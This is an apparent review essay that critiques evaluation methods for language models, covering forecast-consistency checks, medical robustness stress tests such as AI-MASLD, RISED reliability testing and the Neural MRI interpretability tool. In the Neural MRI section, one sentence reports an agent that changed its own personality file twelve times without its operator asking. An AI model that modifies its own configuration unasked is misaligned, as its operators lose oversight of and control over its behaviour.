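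More recent forecasters still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions. The probabilities it gave for a question and its opposite should sum to 1, but the root-mean-square error in that sum was about 0.22. For lists of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the error was about 0.47. Flawed test questions probably don't explain these results. One language model wrote the related questions, another filtered them, and the team found no errors in 150 sets they checked by hand.

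*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was more favourable, concluding that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. The results may differ partly because of how the questions were asked. Andrews and Sarkar put 14 questions about a stock's next-day return to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When they asked each question in a separate session, they could make a sure profit from the answers. When they asked all 14 at once, the profit almost disappeared. Users normally ask one question at a time, so the first result is closer to ordinary use.

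Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made the separate answers more contradictory. A user's uninformed guess of "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. Random variation was not the main cause of the contradictions, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

### How far consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasting questions about 2028. If consistent forecasters were always accurate, testers could use these checks to rank models today. To find out whether consistency goes with accuracy, they compared inconsistency with the Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A lower Brier score is better here, because they do not subtract it from 1 as the Princeton group does. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The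 third column shows whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question would pass.

| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 passes? | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
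| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
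| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined score tracks accuracy moderately well, partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the combined score was only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam. A second score, based on how many standard deviations the forecasts lie from a consistent set, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66. The study tested few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold for future models.

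The third column shows the main limit of the method. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 knows nothing about the events, but it passes seven of the ten checks. It passes the negation check perfectly, for example, because its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1. The two conditional checks, which it fails because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, have the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. This may be because the other checks reward a forecaster for staying close to 0.5, whether or not it has any information.

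Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would find it difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible for real models, but adding more checks cannot guarantee that a forecaster who passes them is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from this outcome and 0 to everything else, so it never contradicts itself, however many questions it answers.

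In practice, consistency and accuracy often go together. Andrews and Sarkar put the stock questions to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and computed the largest sure profit per dollar of bets against each model. The forecaster with 0.60 and 0.55 would lose 7.5 cents on this measure, because the seller's 15 cents come from two one-dollar bets. The models' average losses ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The rankings by consistency and accuracy closely matched, with a correlation of 0.91.

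This is the strongest evidence so far that consistency can stand in for accuracy, but the task is unusual because next-day returns are very hard to predict. A good score probably depends mostly on stating sensible base rates, and contradictory base rates cannot all be sensible. The models also differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in consistency.

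A stricter test is to remove a forecaster's contradictions and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the prices that the trader would set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 in an earlier study to consider each question together with its opposite, negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

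Yuan and colleagues give an example of how correcting inconsistent forecasts can make one of them worse. A forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. These can't both be right. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct.

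For GPT-5.1, this kind of correction removed every contradiction but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also produced fully consistent forecasts, but they were 4.0% worse than the originals. The best method lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, though it left some contradictions. It used a small model, trained partly on known outcomes, that read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions before revising each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of it came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency alone.

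### Reliable incorrectness

Questions with known answers show how often a consistent model is wrong. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models that can run on an ordinary computer and so might suit clinics with poor internet connections. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical question sets, with every question asked in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a physician. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. For example, answers of A, B, B, B and A score 0.6.

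The two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model, with average scores between 0.845 and 0.888. It was also the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions, with 33.0% to 43.5% of answers correct. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but got 49.0% to 65.0% right. On MedQA, which has questions like those on the US medical licensing exam, Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of the 200 questions. Hariprasad calls this "reliable incorrectness" and warns that a doctor who rephrases a question and gets the same answer may take the repetition as a sign of confidence.

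Gemma 2's results on MedQA support that warning. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions and was right on 50 of them, or 39%. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 41% of the time, so trusting only the unanimous answers would not have improved a user's accuracy.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 picked up fixed response patterns from the larger model whose outputs it was trained to imitate, but did not test this. A preference for one option letter would have a similar effect, since a model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent. The study covers only five small models, most from 2024 or earlier, which had to answer in a few words without working through the problem. The result shows that high consistency and low accuracy can occur together in a real model, but not how common this is in larger models.

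### When a model checks its own work

Many AI systems use the same model to produce something and then check it. A coding agent, for example, may write a change to a program and then review it. The review is hard to interpret if the model applies different standards when it writes and when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often the two standards agree in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

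Each of the 12 tests has two steps. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer it. In another, it invents an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. In a third, it is told to give a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, then judges whether the explanation is incomplete.

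Guessing would produce agreement half the time on a yes-or-no test and less often on a multiple-choice one. The score corrects for this by subtracting the chance rate from the observed rate and dividing by 1 minus the chance rate. For example, when models gave a correct answer with correct reasoning, they later approved it 83% of the time, so the score is (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.66. The highest average score was 0.91, on a test in which the model lists attributes of its own example, at least one of them false, and then has to notice the mismatch. The lowest was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, for incomplete explanations.

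Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with medical mistakes, using 215 errors that clinicians had confirmed in conversations between AI systems and patients. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model focused on anxiety and suggested emergency care only if the symptoms got worse. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, such as seizures or bleeding risk, they calculated the share of known mistakes that the model repeated. They also adjusted for how well the model answered exam questions on the same concept.

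More self-consistent models repeated more of the known mistakes, with a coefficient of 1.116 on the log-odds scale. An increase in self-consistency of 0.21, the typical spread, would take a model from repeating 50% of the mistakes to about 56%. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for similarities among results from the same model.

The relationship between self-consistency and mistakes appears only in comparisons between models. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, making it indistinguishable from zero. A hospital therefore could not use the score to find the topics on which its own model is most likely to go wrong. The evidence is also limited because the 440 combinations of model and concept come from only about nine models. Those models differ in many other ways, any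 of which could affect both self-consistency and mistakes.

The association also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without that test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig link the test to the medical errors because a model that accepts its own incomplete explanation as complete might also leave out a safety warning. But this cannot explain the result, because such a model gets a lower consistency score, not a higher one.

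The scoring of that test is also questionable. If a model fails to follow the instruction, writes a complete explanation and then correctly judges it complete, the test records an inconsistency. In several of the tests, "yes" is always the consistent answer, so a model that approves everything gets full marks, just as the forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation check. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated the tendency to approve from self-consistency.

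## AI-MASLD, a stress test for medical language models

Medical exam questions describe a patient after a doctor has organized the story, while real patients digress, worry aloud and contradict the evidence. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested whether this difference makes language models fail. They gave seven models each case twice, once as a clinical summary and once as a patient might tell it, and compared the answers. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research had already found that models with top scores on medical benchmarks changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt.

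The name AI-MASLD comes from metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease, the current medical term for fatty liver. The three researchers, two of whom are doctors at a hospital in Jiaxing, China, compare a model overloaded with irrelevant detail to a liver overloaded with fat.

The same team had already used the name in *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2025), which tested four models on 20 rambling patient stories. In one story, the patient mentions a car accident, snoring, night cramps and feeling weak all day. Three of the four models reported excessive sleepiness, which the patient had never mentioned. The stories had no tidy versions for comparison, so the test couldn't show whether the rambling caused the error. The 2026 study adds tidy versions as a baseline.

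### The rewritten cases

Senior clinicians wrote the cases and the answer keys. There are 40 pairs for each of six kinds of rewriting:

- *Noise.* The rewrite adds 30–50% irrelevant detail. A patient with chest pain also talks about a television gala and a lost insurance card.
- *Lay language.* The model has to pick the most urgent problem. The patient complains at length about hair loss and mentions a sudden chest pain in passing.
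- *Contradiction.* The patient's account conflicts with the clinical findings.
- *Emotion.* The patient describes the symptoms in terrified or despairing language.
- *Timeline.* The patient tells the events out of order.
- *Fairness.* The rewrite changes details such as the patient's sex and age.

In one of the contradiction cases, a patient with liver disease firmly denies drinking alcohol. Blood tests show 890 units per litre of GGT, a liver enzyme that normally stays below about 60. The ratio of two other enzymes, AST to ALT, is 2.7, and a ratio above 2 is typical of liver damage from alcohol. A good answer gives the laboratory results more weight than the denial and names alcohol as the probable cause. GPT-5 did so when it read the clean version of the case, but dropped the diagnosis when it read the version with the emphatic denial.

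This counts as one flip. The study's flip rate is the share of initially correct judgments that become wrong after the rewrite, so it excludes cases the model got wrong at first. GPT-5 was right on 33 of the 40 clean contradiction cases and reversed 9 of those 33 judgments, a flip rate of 27.3%. The researchers calculate the same rate for the lay-language cases.

For noise, emotion and timeline, where the model has to list findings, they use a "metabolic index":

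recall × purity / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the facts in the answer key that the model reports, and purity is the share of the model's reported facts that are in the key. The denominator grows with the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so longer answers score lower. If the key has four facts and a model reports three of them and one irrelevant fact in 99 tokens, recall and purity are both 0.75, the denominator is 2, and the index is 0.28.

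An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers. Two clinicians also graded 48 answers from each model, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shen and colleagues caution that the judge may still have biases.

### Results for the seven models

Four of the models, tested in December 2025 and January 2026, were large commercial systems: GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The other three were smaller Qwen3 models. One was a version of Qwen3-32B that stores each internal number in 4 bits to save memory. The others were Qwen3-8B and a copy of it that the team describes as fine-tuned, or further trained, on medical questions and dialogues.

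On the clean versions of the noise cases, each of the seven models found between 92.5% and 95.0% of the facts. Five of them chose the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 clean cases. After the rewrites, the average metabolic index on the noise cases ranged from 0.64 for the medical model to 4.98 for GPT-5.

The table shows the average index over the three kinds of rewriting that use it, followed by the results for the 40 contradiction cases.

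| Model | Metabolic index, rewritten | Right, clean | Right, rewritten | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.60 | 33 | 29 | 9 | 5 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek | 4.79 | 34 | 38 | 2 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.06 | 39 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.95 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | 1.47 | 38 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 33 | 26 | 9 | 2 | 27.3% |
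| Qwen3-8B, medical | 0.49 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 50.0% |

The models started from different baselines, with between 28 and 40 correct answers on the clean cases. The flip rate also excludes cases that a model got right only after the rewrite. DeepSeek got more cases right after the rewrite than before. GPT-5 lost nine correct answers but gained five, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time if the rewriting had no overall effect.

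Some of these changes may be random. The researchers set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, so they did not measure how often a model would change its answer if given the same version twice. Young and Matthews measured this in their triage study.

Five of GPT-5's nine reversals were on cases that the three other large models still got right. Shen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had made GPT-5 agreeable, and therefore too willing to believe the patient. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

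With emotional language, GPT-5's index fell by 39%, while DeepSeek's rose by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. The researchers propose that emotion gives some models a helpful signal and distracts others. A sample pair from the supplement suggests a simpler explanation for the gains. The answer key lists four findings, including shortness of breath, but only the emotional version mentions breathing ("I can't breathe"). A model that extracted everything from both versions would get a recall of 0.75 on the clean one and 1.0 on the emotional one. If purity and length stayed the same, its index would rise by a third.

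The clean version of the sample contradiction pair should be free of conflict, but it already describes a patient who claims perfectly controlled diabetes and has symptoms that suggest otherwise. It also gives the doctor's suspicions in brackets, such as damage to small blood vessels. The rewrite removes these hints, so a model may do worse on it because the hints are gone, not because it accepts the patient's claim. These are only two of the 240 pairs, but the researchers chose them as representative.

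In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) controlled the facts more carefully. They had a language model play patients with problems such as poor memory, limited medical vocabulary or distress. A second step checked each medical claim against the patient's record and sent invented symptoms back for rewriting, which reduced their rate from 24.2% to 6.7%. Seven open models then tried to diagnose 300 cases by questioning the simulated patients. All seven did worse than with an ideal patient, by 15.3 to 24.5 percentage points, and their conversations were 34% to 55% longer.

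These results support the claim that messy communication lowers performance, at least for the older open models in the study. They don't show how much of the loss is due to the models themselves. Some of the simulated patients withhold information, such as their drinking, until the questioner shows empathy, and Mansouri and colleagues did not have doctors interview the same patients for comparison.

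### An index above its own maximum

The formula for the metabolic index cannot produce the published scores. Recall and purity are never more than 1, so a perfect answer would score 0.5 at 99 tokens and only 3.3 at a single token, yet Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.14 on the emotional cases. The methods section and the supplement contain no scaling factor that would explain the difference. A factor of ten would make the scores plausible for answers of a few dozen tokens, but it is a guess that one was used.

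A constant factor would not change the ranking of the models or the percentage drops, but it matters to anyone repeating the test or applying its cut-offs, such as the minimum index of 4.5 that the researchers propose for emergency triage.

The index is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many relevant facts an answer contains, how long it is, and whether it includes facts that are not in the key. Shen and colleagues infer from the medical model's 0.64 that its answers contained less than a seventh as much relevant information as GPT-5's, but length or extra facts could also have lowered the score. On the clean noise cases, the 4-bit model found about as many of the facts as GPT-5 (93.1%) but had an index of 2.67 compared with GPT-5's 5.1 or so, a difference that must come mostly from length or irrelevant facts.

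Answer length alone cannot explain the much lower scores after rewriting, because the index's denominator only grows from 1.3 for an answer of 20 tokens to 3.0 at the study's limit of 1,024. The 4-bit model's answers to the noisy cases were therefore worse in content too, but the combined index doesn't show whether they left out important facts or mixed them in with less important ones.

### Pseudonormalization

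In advanced cirrhosis, scar tissue can replace so many liver cells that few are left to leak enzymes into the blood. An enzyme test may then look normal although the liver is failing. Shen and colleagues call this pseudonormalization and believe the 4-bit model shows something equivalent. Its flip rates were among the lowest in the study, at 2.6% for lay language and 5.3% for contradictions, but its metabolic index was far below those of the large models. They think it extracted too little information from each case to react to the lay language or contradictions, so its answers rarely changed.

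The general warning is sound, because stability alone is not evidence of skill, as the forecaster that always answers 0.5 shows. A tester who reports a low flip rate should also report how well the model does the task.

The 4-bit model is a poor example, however, because it did the task well. It was right on 37 of the 40 rewritten contradiction cases, compared with 29 for GPT-5 and 38 for DeepSeek, and on 39 of the 40 lay-language cases. A model that had taken in almost nothing could hardly score that well, so Shen and colleagues' description of its judgments as "absent, not stable" does not fit these results.

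The researchers also used different cases for the two measures. They counted flips on cases with lay language or contradictions, and measured extraction on cases with noise, emotion or disordered timelines. The 4-bit model failed at extraction on the emotional cases, where it scored 0.41, but it scored 2.94 on the disordered timelines, about two thirds of Qwen3-Max's 4.29. The results are consistent with a model that judges well but writes poor lists of findings.

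The diagnosis could still be right if the contradiction cases are easy to guess. If every case contains a contradiction, a model that habitually reports one has an advantage. The researchers could check this by adding cases in which the patient's account and the findings agree.

### Compression and medical training

The 4-bit model is a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, but Shen and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-Max, a different and much larger model that they call its full-precision counterpart. The 4-bit model's index on noisy cases was 73% lower, and they blame compression for its weak extraction. But the gap combines the effects of size, training and compression. The right comparison would be with the uncompressed Qwen3-32B, which the team did not test.

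Alkaeed and colleagues made this kind of comparison using reworded medical questions, running eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at both 4 and 16 bits. The effect of compression on the average share of rewordings that altered an answer ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on the diagnostic questions, the share rose from 3% to 7%. Compression tended to make answers slightly less stable, whereas pseudonormalization would make them look more stable. The models were smaller than Qwen3-32B and only had to choose an option, so the study doesn't rule out that compression makes a model worse at extracting facts.

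The evidence on medical fine-tuning is better controlled, because Qwen3-8B and its medical version differ only in the extra training. On the contradiction cases, the base model reversed 9 of 33 correct judgments and the medical version reversed 14 of 28. Shen and colleagues write that a p-value of 0.00049 rules out chance, but according to their supplement, that value comes from comparing the medical model with DeepSeek. A simple test comparing the two Qwen models' reversal rates gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could reasonably explain the difference between them.

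Other studies did not find that medical training generally makes models less stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven general models with medical versions from the same families on two sets of questions. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in answer stability, with the medical version less stable. Another group's biomedical version of Qwen3-8B was about as stable as the original and scored 72% on MedQA, compared with the original's 56%. In Mansouri and colleagues' simulation, a medical version of Mistral 7B lost 22.4 points of accuracy with difficult patients, and the general version lost 24.5.

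None of these studies gave the same contradictions to a model trained on the same data, so the result for the medical Qwen model may well be real. If so, one training recipe did harm, and developers of medical models would have good reason to run the contradiction cases before and after fine-tuning.

### The composite score and the recommendations

The researchers combine their measures into one score by multiplying the metabolic index, 1 minus the average flip rate, and a fairness index. They multiply so that a very poor result on one measure sharply lowers the score, even if the other results are good.

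Before multiplying, the researchers divide each model's metabolic index by the highest in the study, Gemini 3 Pro's 5.06. For GPT-5 the calculation is (4.60 / 5.06) × (1 − 0.162) × 0.825 = 0.628, the value in their table. The score therefore depends on which models are in the study. If a new model had twice Gemini's index, every other score would halve. Qwen3-Max would drop from 0.596 to 0.298 without any change in its answers, which would put it below the researchers' 0.30 line between the large and the weak models.

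Shen and colleagues also match models to hospital departments, recommending GPT-5 for emergency triage because it handles noise best, Gemini 3 Pro for psychiatric intake, and DeepSeek where the patient's account conflicts with the findings. The data are too limited to support these recommendations. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek on noisy cases is 4.98 to 4.76, while the scores for individual cases have standard deviations of 1.01 and 1.91.

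The researchers note that all the clinicians who wrote the cases came from one institution, and they consider 240 cases too few for regulatory approval. They also note that nobody has yet checked whether the scores predict what happens to patients.

### What RISED adds

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) proposes a set of tests for hospitals to run before they start using clinical software. It demonstrates the tests on classifiers that calculate a patient's risk from a table of data, not on language models, but its reliability test addresses two weaknesses of AI-MASLD's flip rate.

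The RISED test alters each patient's data slightly and counts how many yes-or-no decisions change. It divides by the total number of patients and counts corrections as well as new errors. By this measure, GPT-5 changes 14 of 40 decisions in the contradiction cases, or 35%. DeepSeek's rate rises from 5.9% under AI-MASLD's definition to 20%, which is worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 10% and Qwen3-Max's 15%. Most of DeepSeek's changes were improvements, so the AI-MASLD rate is better for measuring harm, while the RISED rate is better for measuring how much the wording affects the answer.

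RISED also accounts for sample size. Bellibatlu calculates a 95% confidence interval for the flip rate and compares it with a limit of 5%. A model passes if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". The 4-bit Qwen model changed 3 of its 40 contradiction judgments, so its interval would run from about 3% to 20% and its verdict would be inconclusive. At a flip rate of 5%, narrowing the margin to about one percentage point either way takes around 1,500 patients.

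In the main demonstration, Bellibatlu trained three kinds of classifier on synthetic patients. The classifiers ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with scores from 0.955 to 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their flip rates were 6.4%, 2.7% and 1.9%, and only the first classifier failed.

The 6.4% flip rate is an average over four perturbations. Adding random noise to the data changed about 10% of decisions, while raising every patient's age by 5% or 6% changed about 3%. If the test had used only the age changes, the flip rate would have been below the 5% limit. The age changes might also warrant a different decision, since a patient of 74 may be at higher risk than one of 70. Bellibatlu acknowledges that the result depends on the chosen perturbations and that no study links the limit to harm.

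One of the RISED results illustrates pseudonormalization better than the 4-bit model does. A classifier trained on records of diabetic patients poorly predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, with a ranking score of 0.636. Its flip rate was only 0.04%, so it easily passed the reliability test. The likely reason is that nearly all its risk scores were well below the cut-off of 0.5, so it answered "no" for almost everyone and small changes in the data could not alter that. A separate RISED test exposed the problem by moving the cut-off, which changed the decision for up to 49% of patients.

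## Neural MRI, a test of a model's internal components

Neural MRI is an open-source program that interferes with a model's internal components, whereas AI-MASLD rewrites the model's input and compares the answers. The program comes from *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), the most literal medical proposal so far, which sets out a discipline for diagnosing, treating and preventing disorders in AI models. The discipline has 15 subdisciplines, ranging from model anatomy to model epidemiology. Jeong trained in medicine and biomedical engineering and is an affiliate professor at DGIST, a science university in South Korea.

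Jeong considers medicine the most mature method for dealing with any complex system whose inner state is hidden, so the argument for using it does not depend on models being like living things. A doctor cannot see a patient's liver, so she works from signs, symptoms and tests towards a diagnosis, then treats the patient and watches what happens. An engineer likewise cannot see why a model invents facts. In Jeong's view, interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, is still at the stage of anatomy, much like Vesalius's description of the liver in 1543, which did not allow anyone to tell hepatitis from cirrhosis.

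The comparison with medicine fits only partly. Anyone with a copy of an open model can read every number in it, although it is hard to know what the numbers mean. They can also damage one copy while keeping another intact. Engineers have their own methods for finding hidden faults, such as failure modes and effects analysis, but the only alternative to medicine that Jeong considers is inventing a new framework.

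### What exists and what is planned

Jeong divides a full diagnosis into five layers of information and is open about how few of them exist:

- The model's internal parts. Neural MRI covers this layer and works.
- Its behaviour. A questionnaire-like battery, the Model Temperament Index, had a design but no large-scale validation when the paper appeared.
- Its operating environment, such as instructions, memory files and tools. This layer is only a concept.
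- The ways in which the environment and the internal parts affect each other, also only a concept.
- Changes over time, again only a concept.

The plan for treating models is "entirely theoretical".

One of the paper's examples shows why scanning a model's internal components is not enough. Over 30 days, an agent on the OpenClaw platform made 12 changes to the file that defined its personality, without its operator asking. Its weights, the numbers fixed during training, stayed the same, so a scan of them would not have detected the changes.

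### The five scans

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each word's list separately. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations.

Neural MRI offers five scans, named after types of brain scan:

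- *Structure (T1)* counts the layers, attention units and parameters. It needs no input text.
- *Weights (T2)* calculates statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer. A region with almost no variation may be doing nothing.
- *Activation (fMRI)* records which parts respond most strongly to a given text.
- *Information flow (DTI)* corrupts the activations at one place at a time and measures how much the output changes. Places with a large effect form the "critical pathways".
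- *Anomalies (FLAIR)* looks for irregularities such as unusually large activations, adjacent layers with almost identical outputs, or sudden drops in confidence.

According to the project page, *Neural MRI Scanner*, the anomaly scan also detects bias and hallucination. The paper lists no signal that measures either one directly, and none of its case studies tests for them.

The program also has a functional test battery, a set of standard prompts for factual recall, multi-step reasoning, working out what a pronoun refers to, ambiguous instructions and known weaknesses. It grades each finding as normal, mild (a deviation to monitor), moderate (a deviation that probably affects some outputs) or severe (a deviation that needs intervention). Jeong treats a moderate grade as a reason for a person to examine the finding, not as a diagnosis, because nobody has established normal ranges.

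### Which model is normal?

The four case studies use small open models from three families: Gemma-2-2B from Google, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba. They rely largely on one prompt, "The capital of France is".

The first case was meant to define a healthy scan. Gemma got "normal" for structure and activation, "warning" for weights, and "notable" for information flow and anomalies. "Warning" and "notable" are not among the program's four grades. The anomaly scores were elevated, but Jeong judged this consistent with a well-trained model and declared Gemma healthy. Jeong had no other scan to compare it with, so the conclusion that Gemma was unhealthy would have been equally hard to refute.

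In the second case, Jeong gave all three models prompts for factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. Gemma's activity was spread evenly over its 26 layers. Llama's was almost all in the MLPs of the first two layers, and Qwen's peaked early, with a smaller rise in the middle. Whether Llama looks dangerously concentrated or Gemma looks wasteful depends on which model is taken as the standard. The functional battery has the same problem. The paper's example of an abnormal result is a recall prompt that activates layers 2–4 when the tester expects layers 8–11, and such a rule would flag an undamaged Llama.

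In an earlier experiment, a simulated survival game, Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time with one assigned persona and 15% with another. Jeong wrongly recorded this as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis. The game tested extremes, and an abnormal result under such conditions doesn't prove a disorder, just as an irregular heartbeat at maximum effort on a treadmill doesn't prove heart disease. The experiment also compared four models with each other without showing what is normal for any of them.

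The proposed remedy is to describe each model on several scales, such as how concentrated its activity is, rather than call it normal or abnormal in absolute terms. A tester would then compare the model with its own earlier state or with closely related models. Unlike a doctor with a patient, the tester can also treat one copy and leave an identical copy untreated for comparison.

Comparing a model with itself is a sound way to find changes, but it cannot reveal a fault already present in the baseline. It also requires an outside standard, because a tester must decide that an answer should stay the same under damage before calling the model fragile for changing it. Later in the paper, Jeong makes the related point that a model is rigid, not robust, if it keeps its answer when new information should change it.

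### Damaging one component at a time

In the third case, Jeong tested how well Gemma withstands damage. For each of ten components (the attention block and the MLP in each of five layers), the program ran three trials, setting the component's output to zero, doubling it, or replacing it with an average value. Gemma's most likely next word stayed the same in all 30 trials.

Jeong concludes that no component is a single point of failure, but the test covered fewer than a fifth of the 52 such blocks in Gemma. The text doesn't list the five layers tested, so they may not have included the first, which other research has found to be the most fragile. The word that survived all 30 changes was "a", as in "The capital of France is a beautiful city", rather than "Paris", so the result is weak evidence of how securely the model holds the fact.

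The fourth case repeated the test on the published instruction-tuned version of each model. Instruction tuning further trains a model that continues text so that it becomes an assistant that follows requests. This time the test used eight components and 24 trials per model.

| Model | Top next word | Its probability | Trials in which the top word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | a | 20.7% | 0 of 30 |
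| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | Paris | 20.2% | 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Paris | 24.4% | 4 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | Paris | 69.8% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Paris | 45.1% | 3 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | Paris | 51.1% | 3 of 24 |

Jeong explains the three patterns by what each base model already contained. Gemma had no circuit for recalling the capital, so tuning built one, which was fragile. Llama had a weak circuit, which tuning strengthened. Qwen's was already strong, and tuning hardly changed it. Jeong calls the Gemma result iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

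The third case contains evidence against this account of Gemma. Jeong replaced "France" with "Poland" in the prompt, then restored the original activations one component at a time to measure how much of the original output each recovered. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the MLPs in layers 18, 19 and 22 scored 0.70, 0.49 and 0.77. Jeong attributes this to country-specific knowledge in the late layers of the base model, so tuning did not have to create that knowledge from nothing.

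The eight failures of the tuned Gemma may not be failures either. Its new top predictions were a colon and a pair of asterisks, which chat models use to begin bold type. The test checked only the next token, so a model that went on to write "Paris" in bold would still have failed. Letting the model finish its sentence would have shown whether it answered correctly.

The models' confidence in their original predictions may also explain the numbers in the table, and more simply. Among the five models whose top word was "Paris", fewer predictions changed when that word's original probability was higher: 8 changed at 20.2%, 4 at 24.4%, 3 at both 45.1% and 51.1%, and 2 at 69.8%. A small change can replace a top word that is barely ahead of the next one. In the tuned Gemma, a change of 0.042 in a raw score was enough. A tester can read the original probability without running a scan, though five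 models are too few to prove that confidence explains the pattern.

### The claim of prediction

Jeong says that Neural MRI can predict from a scan of the base model whether tuning will help or harm. But the tuned models already existed, and the rule about circuits comes from the same three families it is supposed to explain. A real prediction would require scanning a base model, writing down the expected effect of tuning, and only then examining the tuned version. Testing a fourth family could have shown that the rule was wrong. No independent group appears to have repeated the case studies or published a reply to the paper.

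Jeong's second claim is about each model's weakest point. The information-flow scan found that Llama depends most on the MLP in its first layer, with an importance of 0.997 out of 1, and Qwen on the attention block in its first layer, with 1.000. When Jeong disabled those components, the raw score fell by 17.6 for Llama and 18.3 for Qwen. A drop of 17.6 in one word's score, with the others unchanged, reduces its odds by a factor of about 44 million. Gemma had no comparable weak point.

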